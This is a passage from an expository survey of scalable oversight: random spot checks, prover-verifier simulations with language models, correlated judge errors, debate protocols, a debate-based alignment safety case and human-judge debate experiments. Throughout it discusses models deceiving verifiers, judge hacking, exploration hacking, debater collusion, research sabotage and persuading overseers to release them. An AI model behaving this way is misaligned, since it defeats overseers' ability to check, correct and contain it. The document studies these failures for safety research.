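Small checks work better when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Rūsiņš Freivalds found such a check for matrix multiplication in 1977. Suppose a model outputs a grid of numbers, C, as the product of two other grids, A and B. The verifier picks a random string t of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so five independent checks done without mistakes would miss the error at most one time in 32.

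Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with one direct multiplication of 20 × 20 grids, giving the person the same tools and the same total effort. The targets are to accept at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Direct multiplication is exact, but they assume that the person does it correctly only 93.8 per cent of the time, so up to 6.2 per cent of false claims could get through. With five small checks, the person accepts a false claim at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a true one at least 91.1 per cent of the time. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six or more would reject too many true ones. They call the set of review lengths that meet both targets the effective region, which here contains only five.

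In their general model, a person is more likely to do a check correctly if they put more effort into it, and less likely if there is more to read and keep in mind. Splitting a review into smaller checks makes each one lighter, and a false claim has to pass all of them. But each check also gets less effort, and a true claim has more chances to fail. Splitting therefore helps only if the checks are light enough to make up for both disadvantages.

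The result for the grids depends on the assumed difficulty of each task. If the direct multiplication were half as demanding, a reviewer doing it would accept at most 3.4 per cent of false claims and at least 96.6 per cent of true ones, and there would be little reason to split the review. A more expert reviewer could also remove the advantage of splitting it. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people can perform these checks reliably. They cite an earlier experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

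### Simulations with no people in them

The paper's experiments use language models as both prover and verifier. The prover gives an answer with supporting claims, and the verifier accepts it, rejects it or challenges its weakest part. The table shows how often verifiers accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are harder.

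| Prover and verifier | Question set | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
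| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right on the science questions, but not on the harder exam, where only 15 per cent of the answers it accepted unchanged were correct. In two other tests on the science questions, Sonnet deliberately defended a wrong answer. It fooled Haiku in 12 of 198 runs in the first test. In the second, Sonnet was told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. It then fooled Haiku in 18 of 198 runs, but the difference could easily be chance.

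*Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of the ordinary runs, explains the collapse on Humanity's Last Exam as an empty effective region, meaning that the verifier knew too little for any length of review to work. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call missing knowledge one possible explanation. They say the results don't show how often the verifier checked incorrectly or how much a proper check would have found.

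These simulations test neither the theorems nor human verifiers. The verifier was a model that chose its own challenges, followed no threshold rule, and could accept an answer without asking anything. Soundness must also hold against the most effective deception a prover could find, and testing two styles of deception provides little evidence of that.

### Errors that more reviewers do not fix

Adding reviewers is the usual remedy for human error, and it works when people err independently. If each of five reviewers is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 6 per cent of the time. But if all the reviewers get the same 20 per cent of questions wrong, the majority is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, however many reviewers vote. And if 80 per cent of people share a misconception about one question, the majority of a panel of five is wrong 94 per cent of the time, and the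 majority of a panel of 25 is almost always wrong. Rephrasing the question doesn't help if the misconception survives the rephrasing.

Experts share misconceptions too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, so a poll of a hundred of them would have supported it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight.

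Panels of AI judges can have the same problem in an extreme form. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures the correlation between the errors of judges built on the same model, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For juries of Qwen3 models, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 on one benchmark. By the standard formula for correlated samples, seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent ones. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave most members of a panel the same false belief. When all the judges were copies of one model, majority voting preserved the error and larger panels didn't help.

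### How a prover finds a judge's weak points

A low average error rate offers little protection from a prover that can choose what the judge sees. Suppose a judge accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, scattered at random. A prover that could test 300 different wrong answers against this judge would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one the judge accepts, and could then use it every time.

Training carries out this search automatically. The judge's approval is the reward, so whatever wins approval becomes more common, correct or not. The prover needn't intend to deceive anyone. Google DeepMind's alignment team notes, in a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. (RLAIF is training in which an AI model supplies the feedback.) Researchers call it judge hacking when a model learns to convince the judge instead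 of solving the task.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports a training run in which, between steps 101 and 150, the judge accepted 99.97 per cent of the model's complete wrong answers and 97 per cent of the wrong answers cut off by the length limit. The wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic slips, and no strings of characters designed to confuse the judge.

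*Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that the same pressure will act on human reviewers. If people reward research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will mostly be those they are worst at spotting. More training could make those errors even harder to find, so a reviewer's past accuracy may be a poor guide to how well they judge the finished system.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

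*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol for a judge who is systematically wrong on some questions, though we don't know which. It assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. As before, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, but Bob may also choose a class of questions, covering at most a fraction ε of the total, and replace the human answers to them with his own.

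Suppose people misread contract clauses that contain two negatives, and that 1 per cent of clauses do. Alice defends a bad contract by relying on these misreadings. Bob names "clauses with two negatives" as his class and corrects people's answers about them, so Alice loses. Nobody needs to know in advance where people make mistakes, as long as Bob can work it out.

A dishonest Bob can use the same power to overrule correct answers. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of size ε. True claims that have only fragile arguments lose, as they do with robust computations and stable decompositions.

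A complete list of the questions Bob wants to overrule could be far too long to write down. Irving avoids this problem with the cross-examination method of Barnes and colleagues. The protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate needs a human answer, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether Bob may overrule it. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions beforehand shows whether he overrules too many. However, Cliff has to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving hadn't found a way to build up Cliff's decisions gradually during the debate.

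The larger difficulty is deciding which questions to measure ε over. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which people get wrong. One could instead measure ε over the questions that trained debaters actually ask. Observing the debaters would show which questions those are, but we would still be assuming that people answer most of them correctly.

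Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. He also worried that Bob would have too much power, because the questions that matter to a single claim may be such a tiny share of all possible questions that Bob could overrule the answer to every one of them. Alice would then lose however good her argument was.

Irving suggested two ways to set ε. If larger teams with more time answer more accurately, developers could compare their answers with ordinary ones to estimate roughly how often people are wrong, but only if they know which questions to sample. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this sets the limit by what is competitive, not what is safe. Without measurements of human error, ε is little more than a guess. In *AI alignment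 is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call for research on biased judgement, limited attention and other weaknesses in human supervision.

### Why persuasion works on people

The prover cannot sway the algorithm in the graph protocol with arguments, because the algorithm only compares the prover's letter with its coin. A person running the same protocol might also read arguments sent with the letter. A lying prover that names the wrong graph could insist that the person misremembered the coin. If the person is willing to excuse one wrong reply in 20 rounds, the soundness error, which here is the chance of accepting a prover that only guesses, rises from about one in a million to one in 50,000. With five excused replies it is 2 per cent, and with ten it is 59 per cent.

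Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies to a person only if they do each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the model says, including when its answers are accurate but arranged to be confusing. The model can also try to persuade the person only on the one check that matters. When the organiser asks about Lee's two sessions, the model might say that the first 15 minutes of the panel are only introductions and Lee needn't be there. If the organiser finds this convincing, the broken requirement passes every time it comes up, however many rounds are run. The same organiser might have reviewed a thousand honest schedules without a mistake, which is why Zhang and colleagues don't accept an average success rate as evidence for c.

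In Irving's model, a persuasive message is a question that the person answers wrongly. Such questions may be very rare among those people normally meet, but a debater who words its own sub-claims can fill a debate with them. Bob can try to expose the trick, which works only if exposing a manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Bob can also overrule the answer if Cliff allows it, but this works only if Cliff could anticipate the manipulation.

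It is hard to protect a judge from persuasive bad arguments with a warning alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs its judge to ignore persuasive language, but to follow that instruction the judge has to tell a persuasive bad argument from a good one. A judge who could always do that would have little need for the instruction.

A better protection is to rely less on what the prover says. The organiser can look up Lee's times in the original records and apply the rule against overlaps without reading any explanation. Limiting the length of messages also gives the prover less opportunity to persuade, and a proof assistant can do some checks exactly. With enough of these restrictions, a human reviewer does little more than follow an algorithm. But the restrictions can't go that far when human judgement is itself the standard. For example, someone deciding whether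 a clause is fair has to read it, and the prover may have written it.

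## Safety arguments that rest on debate, and the premises they need

Before a company deploys a system whose work its staff cannot fully check, someone has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. Debate theorems can supply part of that argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what the rest would have to contain.

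Earlier sketches of safety arguments for AI relied on the system being too weak to do serious harm, or on safeguards containing it. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, then all at the UK AI Security Institute, assume that the system could do serious harm and try to show that it won't. They call their argument a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind.

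*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This objection applies less to the debate sketch than to most alignment safety cases, because the sketch sets requirements for how developers train the system, where they run it and how they keep correcting it.

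### The chain of claims

In the sketch, an AI company uses the system for its own research. The system is somewhat, but not vastly, better than people at this work. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked data or a false conclusion in the paper.

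The argument that the offline copy is safe has four links:

1. The debate game rewards honesty. When both debaters play about as well as they can, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
2. Training has actually produced debaters who play this well.
3. The error rate stays below a known limit, ε, once the system is in use.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

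Complexity theory mainly supports the premise that good play leads to honesty. It also helps support the claim about training by showing that suitable debaters exist. The other premises need other kinds of support, which some of them lack.

| Premise | Support | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Capable debaters do best by answering honestly | Theorem on prover-estimator debate | Proved, under conditions |
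| The arguments that matter are stable | None yet | Assumed |
| People judge the final sub-claims well | Trial debates could test this | Partly testable |
| A model can stand in for those people | Tests of its capacity for deception could help | Assumed |
| Training reaches near-optimal play | Scores that level off, and a result about simpler games | Weak evidence |
| Neither debater holds back or colludes | Research ideas | Assumed |
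| The debaters are evenly matched | Use of copies of one model | Plausible, not guaranteed |
| The error rate holds in deployment | Continued training on debates | Follows only if the premises above hold |
| A few errors can't cause a disaster | Isolation, resets and threat modelling | Argued, but weakly |

### From good play to true answers

Nobody knows the correct answers to the questions the system works on, so the argument uses an imaginary debate that explores every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge ruling on every branch. This debate would be far too large to run, so the theorem is used to show that a real debate, which follows a single branch, reaches nearly the same answers.

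The argument needs stability because trained debaters will only approximate ideal play, so small errors in the sub-claims mustn't change the conclusion. In the version of the sketch that UK AISI posted online, the box for evidence of stability is blank. Only completeness depends on stability, so a lack of it would mainly make the protocol less useful, but a company that got no answer to most of its research questions might well stop using the protocol.

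No theorem shows that even the exhaustive debate would reach the truth. An expert may know something from having seen thousands of cases but be unable to argue for it step by step. Alice may also get a false conclusion accepted by using a word in two senses. In one sub-claim she could argue that a program is "safe", meaning that it passed its tests, and in another she could use "safe" to mean that it will do no harm. A judge who sees only one of these sub-claims has no reason to object. Cross-examination penalizes this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

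The argument also needs good human judgement at the end of each branch. The people judging must have little systematic bias, and the model that would stand in for them during training must imitate them faithfully. Random mistakes should average out over many rounds of training, but nobody knows how much systematic bias is too much. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, though good judgement there may not carry over to fields without known answers. They expect human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to establish.

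Debate protocols assume that a person can judge each sub-claim correctly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving and Pfau also helped write, gives reasons to doubt this assumption. In a safety assessment, one sub-claim might be that an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is relevant to whether the next model is scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Experts could disagree about that no matter how finely a debate divides the question. Dividing it still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether they are.

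A further problem is that correct judgements can add up to a wrong conclusion when the evidence is correlated. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, and ten research papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1 per cent. But suppose they all rest on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence. The overall risk is then about 5 per cent, some 50 times higher.

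In a comment on UK AISI's post, Wei Dai worried that judges faced with unfamiliar questions would get confused or need a long time to think. Irving broadly agreed, but hoped that a protocol could detect the limits of human judgement and decline to answer beyond them, much as physicists knew the range of speeds and distances over which they had tested Newton's laws before they had a better theory. Dai replied that in philosophy we have no comparable knowledge of where theories hold. Irving also conceded that his approach limits what people can use, because the AI systems might know a better theory while their overseers keep using the old one. That is tolerable only if nobody else gains a decisive advantage by using the better theory unchecked.

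### Whether training finds the winning strategies

Developers could try to show that real debaters play as well as the theorem requires by watching for scores that stop improving and checking that the answers look reasonable. But scores also level off when training gets stuck. Buhl and colleagues point to a result that equilibria are easy to compute in simpler games whose strategies can all be listed in a table. Debate isn't one of those games, and they describe this evidence as weak.

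Their chief concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would score well so that training won't reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the model produces. Suppose Bob knows a reply that defeats one of Alice's favourite tricks but uses it in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 training debates, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the reply never appears, and the developers would see both debaters' scores level off.

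Collusion also involves holding back, since a debater who loses on purpose gives up reward. The premise that neither debater holds back therefore includes the premise that they don't collude. The model that imitates the judge also poses a risk, because it could misreport human judgement to help the debaters. Buhl and colleagues hope to show that this model is too weak to scheme, since it doesn't need to be superhuman, but they admit that the argument may fail if the model is good enough at imitating the judge.

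The safety case needs an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that neither debater is passing up large rewards. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her score barely drops, she probably wasn't relying on Bob holding back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much better a debater could do. None of these ideas yet gives a reliable guarantee, which Buhl and colleagues call a major gap. They are still hopeful because whether a model is giving up reward is a more precise question than whether it is scheming.

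One commenter on the post thought that achieving the exploration guarantee would require solving most of the original problem. If the system knew a password that developers could check but would never stumble on, a guarantee that covered this case would have to make the system reveal any checkable fact it knows. That may be almost as hard as aligning it. The commenter also saw a difficulty that could arise without bad intent: the space of possible debates is so large that more training might always improve the debaters a little, so developers wouldn't know when they had trained enough. These objections apply most strongly to a worst-case guarantee. The commenter thought that more ordinary methods could handle some exploration hacking at some levels of capability.

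Irving described a related failure in Go in a mid-2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns moves that exploit that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong one. Training against an equal doesn't always prevent this. By his account, versions of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, sometimes reached apparently superhuman ratings against copies of themselves and then lost heavily to a human. The developers could see the failure and fix it because a game of Go has a clear winner. Debaters trained on questions that no one can answer might develop the same kind of weakness, and there would be no outside player to expose it.

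Copies of one model may also be unevenly matched on a particular question. Irving notes that a model can be good at producing evidence for a claim and bad at finding the counterevidence, even when the counterevidence should win. Both copies then have the same ability, but Alice has the easier task, and obfuscated arguments are the extreme case of this.

A well-matched opponent would still be valuable. Irving gives the example of Robert Moses, who wrote bills for the New York state legislature with clauses that gave him extra power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. An equally skilled opponent could have pointed them out before the vote. Finding them required only a close reading, whereas an argument in a debate may contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

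### Why the argument covers only low stakes

A debater that plays honestly in training might change its behaviour in deployment, either because the questions are different or because it was only pretending. The proposed remedy is to continue training during deployment, with debaters arguing over every answer and action and the developers regularly retraining the system on the results.

If the training signal is perfect, a system's total loss compared with an aligned system is at most about ρk√T, up to a constant factor, where ρ is the largest loss one bad decision can cause, k is the number of decisions between updates and T is the total number of decisions. Suppose one bad decision can lose at most £10 and the system is updated after every ten decisions. Over a million decisions, ignoring the constant factor, the bound is £100,000, or 10p per decision, while a system that got every decision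 wrong could lose £10 million. The bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions because the system keeps learning from its mistakes.

If one decision can destroy everything at stake, ρ is the value of all of it and the bound is useless. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a year will make about ten errors. If each costs £100, the yearly loss is about £1,000, which a company could easily accept. If any error would be an irreversible disaster, the chance of one passes 50 per cent after about 700 decisions, and the chance of getting through the year without one is about 1 in 22,000. Keeping the yearly risk below 1 per cent would take an error rate of about one in a million. Retraining can't help with such errors, because the developers could learn from one only after it had done its damage.

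Buhl and colleagues therefore try to keep the stakes low by design. They estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take, and argue that the system can't commit that many in one run. For example, if each of a run's 1,000 actions has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions, it would succeed in about one run in nine million.

But a scheming system's errors wouldn't be independent. It could behave perfectly in 999 runs and commit all ten bad actions in the next. Its overall error rate would be 1 in 100,000, well inside the limit. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the effect of each error, and their argument concerns the number of errors in a single run. But the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions, which doesn't stop errors from clustering in one run. The later protocol of Li and colleagues would suit this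 step better because its guarantee holds for every individual question.

In the sketch, a separately trained version of the model also debates whether the finished paper contains false claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of several debates. If a false paper passes one debate 10 per cent of the time, and the debates fail independently, it passes five only once in 100,000 attempts. But the debates don't fail independently if the paper exploits a misconception that every judge shares, and it may then pass all five almost as often as it passes one. A paper can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that such a paper might pass, and they rely partly on debates over the individual steps of the research to catch it.

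Another commenter expected the arrangement to break down sooner, with the debaters, the simulated judge or all three together persuading a person to let them out. A member of the team agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch. The sketch had paid too little attention to the risk that people would abandon the safeguards or the agent would interfere with its own retraining. The team had treated the low-stakes claim as a stopgap because it ultimately wanted to cover high stakes.

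When the stakes are high, developers would need a way to measure very rare failures. Testing alone is poorly suited to this. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure, all representative of real use. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an alternative that the Alignment Research Center hopes to develop. Researchers would track the structure that training builds inside a model, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without having to observe any, and then train the model to lower that estimate. This is still a plan, and the centre is working on the mathematical tools it requires.

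### The dispute over superhuman systems

The sketch assumes a system that isn't vastly superhuman. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that any existing method of scalable oversight would work for systems beyond that level. He said that the problem of obfuscated arguments still has no good solution and could affect any method in which models help to supervise themselves, not just debate.

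He doesn't think success with present models settles the matter. Human debaters can exchange dozens of points over several hours, but he says models lose accuracy after a few turns. Superhuman debaters won't have that limitation, so today's experiments may miss whatever goes wrong in longer debates. People can also still judge the work of most present systems.

Mistakes also become more serious. Irving imagines that developers of superhuman systems get their oversight wrong 20 per cent of the time, for both capability and alignment. A capability failure leaves them with a weak model, so they notice the problem and try again, but they can't try again after an alignment failure because the model takes over. Over five generations, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 67 per cent. The 20 per cent is only illustrative, but the asymmetry holds at any failure rate. This is the low-stakes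 restriction applied to whole models instead of single decisions.

Irving still thinks theory could help. Researchers can describe a superhuman system mathematically before anyone builds one, then look for oversight methods that provably succeed or fail in the model. He co-founded a research organisation, Resolution, partly to do this. He argues that AI companies do hardly any such work, and that AI systems can speed it up because a proof is easy to check. Choosing the right definitions is harder to automate, and a theorem about a poor model of superintelligence could be true but irrelevant to real systems.

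His optimism is limited. He expects developers to fail if they have to get models' behaviour exactly right, but getting close might be enough if models that help train their successors tend to correct small errors. He also thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, and would like development to slow down now. A slowdown would leave room for oversight methods that work but make training several times slower, which companies in a race would be reluctant to adopt.

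Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. He and Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or ones much like them, probably could not align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

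Yudkowsky makes his wider case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement he wrote with others at the institute. It argues that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result of building such systems with anything like current methods is human extinction. It calls for an aggressive policy response. On this view, a safety case for a slightly superhuman research assistant does little good unless it gives people enough time or knowledge to deal with the systems that come next.

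Irving and Yudkowsky agree that current methods provide no guarantee at this level. Much then depends on how long AI systems remain capable enough to help with alignment research but not capable enough to defeat their overseers. The commenter who expected the debaters to talk their way out doubted that there would be any such stable period. The UK AISI team member expected a useful one, in which other safeguards would block crude attacks and debate would catch subtler sabotage. Neither offered a measurement, and Irving's own forecast leaves only two or three years.

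Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who helped to invent debate, thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution themselves while AI progress is accelerating. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gives some evidence that they can do alignment research. In that study, AI systems worked on ten known alignment failures, and 28 people experienced in AI safety provided the human comparison. But public benchmarks or automated audits could score all of that work. The paper cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and deciding whether a superhuman system's safety case holds is research of that kind.

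## Experiments with human judges

A safety case built on debate depends on people judging debates well. Since 2022, several teams have measured how well they do this. Usually, one debater defends the right answer to a question whose answer is known, the other defends a wrong one, and the researchers count how often a person picks the right one. Barnes and Christiano had earlier looked for tricks that beat the debate format, but most of the later studies test whether debate raises judges' average accuracy.

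### Short debates that made no difference

The early results were disappointing. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words and hard questions, each with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Experienced writers read the stories and wrote one short argument for each answer, backed by up to three quotations. Then 194 crowdworkers answered the questions, with 90 seconds for each, far too little to read a story. They rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the quotations, and the story with both quotations and arguments. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and quotations but no arguments.

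The writers of those arguments didn't respond to each other, so the group tried again with rebuttals. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues kept the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. After reading arguments and counter-arguments, the judges were right 72.2 per cent of the time, wrong 20.7 per cent, and abstained the rest. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the scoring favoured abstaining unless a judge was at least 75 per cent sure, the judges gave wrong answers 13 to 14 per cent of the time, with or without the arguments.

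In both experiments the judges could partly check the story for themselves, which left the debaters less to add.

### Taking the story away

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) never let the judge see the story. The debaters could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine, but the judge had to rely on the debaters' claims about the rest. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time.

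Judges picked the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). A gap this large would appear about 4 per cent of the time if the two methods were equally good. The debates were also shorter and revealed, on average, only 3.5 per cent of the story. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the last point, which is the same problem as in the Alaska and Bali example. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

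The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were then right in 78 per cent of 87 debates and 80 per cent of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than the students, often repeated quotations, and seldom engaged with its opponent's arguments.

With better-prepared models, debate again had an advantage over consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. The model drafted 16 arguments for each turn, and a second step selected the most persuasive. The team trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. These 21 made 953 judgements in the test phase. They were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 78 per cent with consultancy. People who saw only the question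 and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time, and people who can read the whole story are right at least 89 per cent of the time.

The gap between debate and consultancy was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and narrower when they could question the models (p = 0.048). Surprisingly, asking questions did not improve accuracy in debates. Judges' confidence did help predict their accuracy. When the researchers excluded verdicts on finished debates in which the judge was less than 75 per cent sure, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94 per cent of them.

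It is hard to say how much of this comes from the arguing, because the judges saw arguments and verified quotations together. The crowdworkers in the first experiment had done best with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues say that their results hold only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, the dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge who had never read the real one could not tell.

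### Judges with opinions of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used the science of COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong feelings, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. From 650 candidates, the researchers picked 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources supplied by the researchers, and the judges could question it.

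Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent over 448 consultancies, in which the judge had a single adviser. The final ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), although each judge gave several verdicts, so the 896 sessions carry less information than sessions with 896 different people would. Most of the gap came from judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent in consultancies. Sceptical judges ended at 69.0 per cent with debate and 64.3 per cent with consultancy, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.2).

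In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, 507 people each judged one case under one of five conditions. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with consultancy.

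The debate group happened to start below 50 per cent, so tossing coins would also have improved its score. With about 90 judges in the group, the margin of error around 57.6 per cent is about ten points either way, so the result is consistent with pure guessing. The final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

Combining the judges' verdicts helped more. When the researchers grouped the judges and counted their votes, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement.

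This experiment is closer to real oversight than the story experiments, because the debaters knew more than the judges without the researchers hiding any text. It also had no verified quotations, and accuracy was about 30 points lower than in Khan and colleagues' debates. The questions and judges differed too much to attribute the gap to any one cause, but the result is a reason not to expect 88 per cent accuracy elsewhere.

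### Persuasion that works for either side

*AI safety via debate* relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can cancel the honest side's advantage. Models wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers made 64 altered versions in which one side used a rhetorical trick: planting an early impression, including a logical fallacy, overusing jargon or padding its case. Half of these versions favoured the side accusing the real culprit, and half favoured the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story.

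The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own.

Two features of the design probably make the effect larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only versions that had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out the jargon or the fallacy, as debate is supposed to allow. However, the tricks were generic, and a system that tailored them to its judge could be more effective.

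The 88 judges who correctly said which side had used a trick chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect people from it, but the judges answered this question after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a speaker may be readier to call that speaker biased. Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the second pair may have been harder.

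A person with only one adviser has even less protection. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People found the model more informative and collaborative when it was promoting the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the effect, which somewhat supports letting a second speaker reply.

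Explanations can mislead in the same way even when no one intends them to. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine, and found that people relied too heavily on the explanations when the explanations were wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar overreliance. On 122 items about which the model had low confidence, people adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

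### One step at a time

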